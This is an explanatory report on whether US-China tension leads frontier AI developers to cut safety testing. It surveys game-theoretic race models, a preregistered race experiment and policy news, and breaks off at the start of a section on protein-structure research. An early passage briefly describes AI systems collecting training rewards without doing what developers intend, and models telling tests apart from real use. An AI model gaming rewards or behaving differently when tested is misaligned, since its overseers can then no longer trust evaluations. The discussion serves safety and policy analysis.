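# Does interstate tension make AI developers cut safety corners?

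## What is being asked, and what evidence could answer it?

Many people who work on AI policy believe that hostility between countries, especially between the United States and China, makes AI more dangerous. They reason that developers who fear being overtaken by a rival country hurry and therefore test less, and that governments with the same fear let them. This may well be right, but it is a claim about cause and effect, so checking it requires knowing who the developers are, what they now do for safety, and what it would look like for them to do less because of a foreign government rather than for some other reason.

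Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work. The California State Assembly's analysis of a 2025 bill describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems, whose developers use an extraordinary amount of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known developers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that there are around five serious competitors, and a dozen at most.

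AI developers have a problem that makers of bridges and aircraft do not, which is that no one yet knows how to align an AI system reliably. Alignment means making the system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this is hard. Developers train a system partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system often finds a way to collect it without doing what they want. Even when the behaviour looks right, the trainers largely do not know what goal lies behind it, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in use.

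Before releasing a model, developers test whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. The results can change a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also warns that testing has become harder because models more often tell a test from real use.

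A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) cautions that companies' implementation of them can be mixed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, however, California law now requires advanced developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting serious safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Published frameworks help outsiders judge whether safety work is shrinking, because a company cannot easily drop a written rule without leaving evidence.

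### Tension and cut corners

Interstate tension means hostility between governments that makes each fear the other's gains. It does not include commercial competition between firms, however fierce, even when the firms are in different countries.

Tension between the United States and China has risen and fallen quickly. In 2025 President Trump escalated a trade war, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths. By September 2026 the two governments were extending a trade truce and setting up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).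 Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Estimates of the American lead in AI vary. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported two estimates: six to nine months, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and almost no lead in model quality, according to Stanford's AI Index. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence at all.

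Cutting safety corners here means doing less testing, accepting weaker safeguards or waiving a check that the developer or the state would have required if interstate tension were lower. A company that tests a model for ten days has cut a corner if it would have tested for thirty under less tension. If it had always planned on ten days, the testing may still be too short, but tension did not shorten it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done under less tension, so any answer has to estimate it from things that outsiders can count, each of which also has explanations other than corner-cutting.

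| What to count | What a cut corner would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | Less time between a finished model and its release | Faster or more automated tests |
| Staff and compute for safety | A falling share of either | Rapid growth elsewhere in the company, or safety staff moving into product teams |
| Thresholds | A framework that tolerates more dangerous abilities before safeguards apply | New evidence that the old threshold was too strict |
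| Checks | A waiver for a test or review that the rules required | Another check that already covers the same risk |
| Reports | A release without the promised safety report | Slow paperwork, or details too sensitive to print |

Spending is the hardest of these to interpret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that money spent on safety is difficult to separate from money spent on a better product. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. The paper argues that fierce competition should push companies to spend heavily on preventing many ordinary accidents while neglecting research into rare catastrophes. If so, a company's total safety budget could rise under pressure while the part that matters most for alignment fell.

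### From a threatened government to a shorter test

Interstate tension can lead a developer to shorten a safety test only if several things happen in sequence.

A government must first feel threatened, and it can be wrong about the threat. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American officials could be reacting to a race that China has not entered. Their reaction would have the same effects on American companies whether or not China was racing. It might also start a real race, since China may feel compelled to compete if it thinks the United States is racing.

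The government must then change what it buys, funds, permits or demands. Many such changes have been made or proposed. Ferguson recounts that in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy for what it called an "AI-first warfighting force". In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed with Xi in September 2026 to set up an AI alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American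 leadership.

Next, the change has to alter the developer's incentives. If a government drops a rule requiring ten days of testing, a company that already tests for thirty days for its own reasons has no new reason to test less. Repeal could change just as little in the United States, where there has been so little federal regulation to drop. Ferguson's list of constraints on the American AI race, which runs from electricity to the supply of engineers, does not include regulation. Threats and contracts may affect incentives more than repeal does. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. That is a strong incentive, but the episode alone does not show whether fear of China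 was behind it.

Last, safety effort has to change in response, and it could increase. A government that feels threatened may insist on models that its enemies cannot steal or sabotage, and armies want reliable weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the risk from AI seriously, grants that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

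Interstate tension may also affect a developer directly, if its own leaders fear the rival state and act on that fear without any government pressure. Anthropic declared in May 2026, in a statement that Ferguson quotes, that it was "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. People who believe this have a reason to hurry, but they also have a reason to want a lead large enough to give them time for safety work, as supporters of chip export controls argue.

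Causation can also run the other way. Companies that want looser rules for ordinary business reasons can talk up the foreign threat until the government feels threatened. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a researcher who worked on a study of this lobbying describes how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article allows that some of these advocates are sincere. The claim is hard to test because sincere and insincere advocates make the same arguments.

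Tension can also make AI less safe without any developer cutting corners, but that effect is outside the question here. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If an American laboratory never learns of a useful Chinese technique, its models may be worse aligned even if it skips no tests and waives no rules.

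### Two races at once

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Either race could produce the same conduct. In the commercial race, a company that spends an extra month on testing risks losing customers, investors and staff to a company that does not. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this mechanism and cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it is concerned about late-stage development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, they would face this pressure even if China had no AI industry.

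The main obstacle to answering the question is that American developers compete with each other and with China at the same time, using the same models and release dates, so the effects of the two races are hard to separate. Their leaders often mention both together. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned of "race conditions", which Axios glosses as pressure to outpace "rivals or rival nations". When Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, the new wording depended on whether the company still had a "significant lead", which either an American or a Chinese competitor could erase.

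Researchers do not always distinguish competition between AI developers from competition between states. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among AI developers "or state-like actors", so we cannot tell from the experts' answers which kind worries them.

The races may also intensify each other. Ferguson thinks they do, and argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce American companies' need to be ruthless. The idea is attractive because it would make diplomacy a remedy for both races. But he bases it largely on an analogy with the Cold War and the Mafia families of the same period. We can't learn from an analogy how much of the companies' ruthlessness would survive a treaty, and quite possibly most of it would.

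### What a good test needs

A good test needs a comparison, either with less tense times or with developers less exposed to the tension. Comparing years can easily mislead. In 2025, for example, the trade war escalated and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks. This doesn't show that tariffs make AI safer, because models were also becoming more capable throughout, which gave companies more to cover in their policies and governments more to fear.

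Few developers outside the rivalry are available to compare with those inside it. Even in Europe, the natural place to look for them, Ferguson counts only one AI company of note, France's Mistral, and its most advanced model ranked 114th on the leaderboard he consulted. Comparisons within the United States are more promising. A company that depends on defence contracts is more exposed to relations with Beijing than one that sells subscriptions to the public, so if tension matters, the two should behave differently when it rises.

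The partial thaw of late 2026 offers another way to test the question. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying in November that relations had kept a generally "stable and positive trajectory". Competition among American companies continued over the same period. If hostility between the states had been leading developers to shorten safety tests, the shortening should now slow or reverse. A few months is too little time to tell, and chip restrictions tightened in the week of the summit, so it is unclear how much tension has eased.

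A test also needs a measure of safety effort recorded before and after tension rose, and some way to rule out commercial causes. Timing helps identify those causes. If a company shortens its tests the week after a domestic competitor's launch, it is probably responding to the competitor. Decisions in which no commercial rival had a stake are better evidence, and military history is relevant because it includes such decisions, such as a government's choice to skip trials of its own weapon.

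The available evidence comes in four kinds, none of which meets the whole standard. The first is formal models, which show what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys several, including one in which a low risk of disaster keeps two firms racing forever and a high risk stops them. Such results can reveal that an argument depends on an unstated condition, but they can't show that any real company meets it. Models of two "competitors" also often don't specify whether these are firms or countries.

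In experiments, researchers put people in an artificial race and observe what they choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development, and tested whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Because researchers set the rules, they can isolate a cause in a way that no study of real companies can. But the players have no board of directors or government, and nobody has shown that an AI developer under pressure decides as they do.

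Unlike experiments, historical cases involve real states and real fear, and there is sometimes a dated record of a test that was not done. But there are few such cases, and each has many causes. Reactors and vaccines also differ from AI models in ways that may matter, including how well their makers understood what they were testing.

The only direct evidence on AI developers themselves comes from documents: frameworks and their revisions, laws, executive orders, speeches, and company statements. These are good evidence of what changed and when, but much weaker evidence of why, because a company that wants to ship sooner to increase revenue has a strong incentive to cite competition with China instead.

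A private memo is more trustworthy than a speech, and an admission that embarrasses its author is more trustworthy than one that helps to win a contract. The best evidence would be a record made at the time, showing that someone with authority over a particular test dropped it, gave the foreign rival as the reason, and had no competing firm to worry about. Archives of old weapons programmes can contain such records. The internal files of AI companies might too, but they are mostly closed.

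## What do race models predict when rivals grow more hostile?

A race model is an imaginary competition with a few exact rules. Researchers decide what each competitor can do and how much it values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. In several models of AI races, hostility is a number, so researchers can raise it, hold everything else fixed and calculate the effect on safety, which they can't do with real rivals such as the United States and China.

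### How enmity lowers safety

Much later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

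A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research was close to this, since people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It was probably closer in 2013 than it is now, when developers can try out each other's models. Under this assumption, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

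Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount, ε. Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Its own win is worth *s* on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning in the rival's place is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost falls on the races that the team would have won anyway, a share of 1/*n*, because its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That comes to ε/*n*. The team goes on cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and stops when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which means that

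*s* = µ/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so wherever the formula gives a larger number the team takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

With two teams and µ at 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains just enough to make up for the largest possible difference in ability. If enmity is 1 and both teams begin with safety at 0.8, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and loses 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, so both cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the disaster risk is 50%. If enmity is only 0.5, a team that starts from full safety gains 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the same cut and loses 0.005, so it has no reason to begin cutting, and the risk is zero.

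The results change if each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A stronger team then takes more precautions, because it can do so and still expect to win. For two teams, the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1, where *c* is the team's capability and *e* is enmity. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, the mean of the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1. At enmity 1 the winner's safety averages 2/3 ÷ 2 = 1/3, and the disaster risk is 67%. At enmity 0.5 it averages 2/3 ÷ 1.5 = 4/9, and the risk is 56%.

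If each team knows both teams' capabilities, safety depends on the capability gap. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the trailing team must cut its own safety to just under *s* minus the gap. Winning that way is worth *s* minus the gap, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, so overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than the gap divided by *e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at the gap divided by *e* or at 1, whichever is lower. The gap between two randomly drawn capabilities averages 1/3, so at enmity 1 the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

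At enmity 0.5, the leader's safety is twice the gap, up to a maximum of 1. The cap applies in the quarter of races where the gap is wider than 0.5, and it lowers average safety by about 8 percentage points. The risk is therefore 42%. Without the cap, average safety would double to 2/3 and the risk would fall to 33%.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
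|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

*Disaster risk for two teams with µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

In every column, the risk of disaster rises with enmity or stays level, so the model supports the common belief that tension leads developers to cut safety corners. But the size of the effect varies a great deal. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 adds no risk because safety stays at its cap. A further increase to 0.75 creates a one-in-three chance of disaster. A government could therefore learn little about the risk of the next quarrel from several that passed harmlessly.

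In the no-information formula, the risk also depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, *en*. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 50% to zero, but if two more teams then join, the risk returns to 50%.

### The gamble of a capable laggard

Teams in this model cannot hold a technology back until they understand it better, though real governments often can. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states choosing whether to wait when the technology's failure would hurt both. It examines when a state will deploy the technology before learning how to minimise its risks.

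In an invented example with the same payoffs as before, a trailing state that waits has a 20% chance of eventually winning and an 80% chance of losing safely to a careful leader. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing safely and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Its expected payoff is 1 − 0.8*e* from waiting and 0.8 − 0.4*e* from deploying, so it should deploy whenever enmity (*e*) is above 0.5. If the state were less capable, and deploying gave it only a 25% chance of winning with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.8.

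*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds this pattern in a more detailed model. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If they are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on gaining the advantage by cutting corners on safety. Greater enmity can only make this gamble more attractive, because a state that didn't mind losing would have no reason to hurry.

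The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind but still has a chance. The shared risk can even fall when such a rival catches up, since it can then hope to win without gambling. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know each other's capabilities, where a tie is the worst case because the smallest cut in safety decides the race. The results differ because players in Armstrong's model can't wait. It is hard to say which model better describes AI, and estimates of the American lead conflict, so it is unclear whether China is level or behind with a chance of winning. If it is behind, the worst corner-cutting might happen in Chinese laboratories, and a study of American companies would miss it.

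The model also implies that safety research can raise the chance of disaster. In the example above, suppose that deploying early at first carried a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of losing and a 40% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.6, a trailing state would rather wait (0.52 against 0.48). If researchers then halve the risk of disaster from early deployment, restoring the original odds, the state prefers to deploy early (0.56 against 0.52), and the overall chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. Economists call this risk compensation. People take more risks when something becomes safer, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

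The effect depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the state in the example would have gambled either way, so halving the danger halves the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the warning to rivals who are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, for whom risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of a safety improvement. Safer technology still helps when hostility is already severe enough for states to use whatever they have, so this is not a general argument against making AI safer.

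### What rivals know about each other

Governments spend heavily to learn how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) concludes that whether this makes a race safer depends on how reliably a small advantage wins it.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors keep the score *c* − *s* but add luck, so the higher score no longer wins for certain. A parameter they call decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance is about 52% if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's. They suggest that decisiveness is low while researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high once the method is known and progress depends on effort.

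Learning a rival's capability can then make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states find that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear, so both can be careful. If they find that they are close, each cuts safety to edge ahead. The danger of a close race dominates when decisiveness is high, making secrecy safer, while openness is safer at lower decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Nobody knows what *m* is for AI, so a government can't use the result to decide whether to publish its progress. But the result does show that the same disclosure could make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end.

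They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how fear of being behind can speed up a programme. It's weaker evidence about safety, because the account describes a state building many missiles quickly and doesn't identify a test that anyone skipped.

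In all three of the paper's information cases, states keep safety the same or lower it as enmity rises. Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, but also because the technology is so powerful that losing would be terrible. A state would not risk much to beat even a bitter enemy to a slightly better tank. So enmity over AI could keep rising while relations between states improved, because AI was becoming more powerful.

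Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company that comes second still has a powerful model. In the earlier example (two states, µ = 1, no knowledge of capabilities, the higher score certain to win), if the two sides' safety counts equally, their formula gives a disaster risk of 75% at enmity 1, up from 50%, and 25% at enmity 0.5, up from zero. The risk rises because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and so takes less care.

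### The same pressure without a foreign rival

The players in these models need not be countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no governments involved. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of being first, while more safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI.

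Suppose an industry divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and hostility between them doesn't increase. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so total spending on speed rises, spending on safety falls, and any AGI that arrives is more likely to be catastrophic.

There is also a critical number of firms, above which AGI is so dangerous that a firm expects to lose on balance from achieving it. Firms still race, Dziuda explains in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. That could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions to hurry towards AGI, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

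Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. They make AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that, but can make it safer when there are fewer, because a firm with more to spend can put more into both speed and safety.

A model published a year earlier by one of the three economists shows that more competitors can lead to more safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how far to restrain a technology. The least restrained player determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and the survivors then compete for a prize with what they have built. Two players are the worst case. With more players, a small loosening by one is less likely to change who wins, so each has less reason to loosen. The effect of a new competitor depends on whether it divides a fixed pool of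 resources or only makes victory less likely for everyone.

In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, so a more careful player gives up strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every player therefore copies the one who most wants to win. If one of two governments became friendlier but the other, which was more eager to win, did not, the risk would stay the same.

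In race models, a company has the same reason to cut its testing whether the pressure comes from China or from a domestic competitor, so the models don't help distinguish interstate races from commercial ones.

### Does safety really cost speed?

Each of these results depends on safety slowing a competitor down or weakening its product. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if alignment work slows capability growth, rivals will cut it to the minimum they can get away with. That argument doesn't apply if alignment work doesn't slow capability growth.

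Some safety work plainly sets a developer back in the race. Testing a finished model for a month, for example, keeps it from customers for that month. Work that also makes the product easier to sell, such as training a model to follow instructions, may not set the developer back. In Armstrong's model, µ measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. If µ is 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions even at enmity 1, so hostility has no effect. If the teams know both capabilities, halving enmity from 1 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, and both figures are well below the earlier 67% and 42%. The models therefore most strongly support a narrow prediction, that hostility will shorten slow checks that customers never notice. They give much less reason to expect it to reduce safety work that also improves the product.

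Even the link between speed and danger is an assumption. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that a country's fast development might cause small accidents, which might turn the public against AI and slow that country's progress. A country that expected this would have a selfish reason to be careful.

### Does the winner take everything?

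Enmity is high in these models partly because winning is supposed to be worth so much. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the conditions under which superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since gradual improvement would let other states build their own superintelligence and keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that people who want to race must believe these conditions will hold, but it doesn't argue that they will.

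Experts disagree about this. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a finish line. In that kind of race, a country that is six months behind has lost very little. Coming second may even be an advantage, as Abraham and colleagues note, if the laggard can benefit from the leader's efforts.

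If AI competition is more like a marathon than a race to a single decisive victory, hostility should do much less harm to safety. But governments act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly expects a decisive victory has the same incentive to hurry as if it were right.

### Would fear of disaster hold rivals back?

Abraham and colleagues work out when rivals who understand that a disaster would hurt them both will be careful, whatever they think of each other. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. (This *c* is unrelated to capability.) If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A*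 − *B*) and loses *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 1.5. If the countries are on tolerable terms and second place is worth 6, accelerating gains 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is less than the cost of 1.5. Neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back. If relations sour until second place is worth only 2, accelerating gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both held back. Hostility has created the dilemma even though the danger has not changed.

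Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would be the more hopeful kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. They reason that anything powerful enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be ruinous to lose control of, so the belief that motivates the race also makes the race terrifying. (Other authors have modelled rivals slowing down together, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) for two firms and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) for two states.)

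Restraint in a trust dilemma is fragile, however, because fear of disaster has to compete with fear of the rival. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If being at China's mercy is as bad as losing control, which is enmity 1, the United States faces a 20% chance of the worst outcome by waiting and a 10% chance by building, so it builds. If a Chinese system would carry the same 10% risk of losing control, and Americans minded a Chinese victory less than a disaster, waiting would become the better choice once enmity fell below about 0.44.

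*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because in its model the size of the disaster hardly affects a state's decision to race. If a catastrophe would strike a state regardless of who caused it, it counts equally against racing and holding back, so it cancels out. The paper applies Dziuda's reasoning about firms to a geopolitical race for AGI. The argument is persuasive if the rival is certain to go ahead and would be just as careless, but not if the rival would stop when the state did, because then stopping removes the danger. The two papers therefore differ largely in what each government believes the other will do, and hostility makes a government more likely to believe that its rival will go ahead regardless.

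### Is a state a single player?

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies but not countries. The actual race involves both, and American companies decide most of their own release dates.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ from one pair of teams to another but don't pursue it. Their method does extend to a simple case, a race between two American and two Chinese companies in which µ is still 1 and no company knows any company's capability, including its own. Each company has one domestic rival and two foreign ones. A cut in its safety is equally likely to take the win from any of the three, so the enmity in the formula becomes the average over them. If each company's enmity is 0.5 toward its domestic rival, for commercial reasons,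 and 1 toward each foreign rival, the average is 0.83. Safety is then 1/(4 × 0.83) = 0.3, and the disaster risk is 70%. If the hostility between the states disappeared and enmity toward foreign rivals fell to 0.5, the risk would still be 50%.

The 0.5 is invented, and a different figure would divide the blame differently. It is harder to know whether companies feel the extra enmity towards foreigners at all. An executive who regards a Chinese laboratory as one more competitor already has an enmity of 0.5, and interstate tension won't change that company's safety work unless a government passes its own fear on to it.

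## Do people take more risks when they are racing?

Race models describe how perfectly rational competitors would behave. To test whether real people become less careful when they compete, researchers can either set up an artificial race or study a line of work that already has data on both competition and care.

### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired them anonymously and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it ran for nine rounds on average.

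The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in the round it was played, whatever the rival did.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback for playing Unsafe, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Those who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and those who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

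| Strategy against a rival who always plays Safe | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

*Expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules of the experiment.*

Choosing Unsafe every time is a terrible strategy when the risk is 90%, but choosing it once works very well at every level of risk, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. A player could therefore take the risk seriously and still have a good reason to choose Unsafe occasionally.

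### Two failed predictions

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions and how they would test them. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict Unsafe play. They measured this taste by having each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

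Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for who the players were. The adjustment matters because the researchers ran this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%.

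After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The two they emphasise are that people played Unsafe more often after their rival had done so, and more often when they were behind.

These findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data. Anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by luck. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. The findings could still be true, but confirming them would take a new experiment.

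The finding about rivals is the more believable of the two. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, which is unlikely to be luck. Reckless players happening to meet each other is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers paired people at random. But in the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, the effect was smaller and just missed the 5% significance threshold. That model adjusts for each pair's general level of recklessness, which may hide some of the copying. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as cause and effect.

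The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is much weaker, although the paper takes its title from this effect. The effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also applies only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely than laggards to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives little support to the theoretical prediction that laggards will gamble.

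Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players using four simple strategies, such as copying the rival's last move. The simulation roughly reproduced how often people played Unsafe, but they picked the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match is not an independent test.

The researchers never varied the competition, which is a more basic limitation. Every player had one rival and raced for the same prize, so we can't tell whether racing made anyone less careful. Some players may have chosen Unsafe just for the extra 1.4 points. A test of racing would need a comparison group with no rival, or with less to win. Earlier contest experiments reviewed in the paper found that people often take more risks when the winner gets more of the prize or when they are unlikely to win, though the results depend on how the contest is designed.

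### Rushed proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes. The archive includes dates that show roughly how long a team worked on each shape and objective scores for the quality of the work, both of which are rare in other fields.

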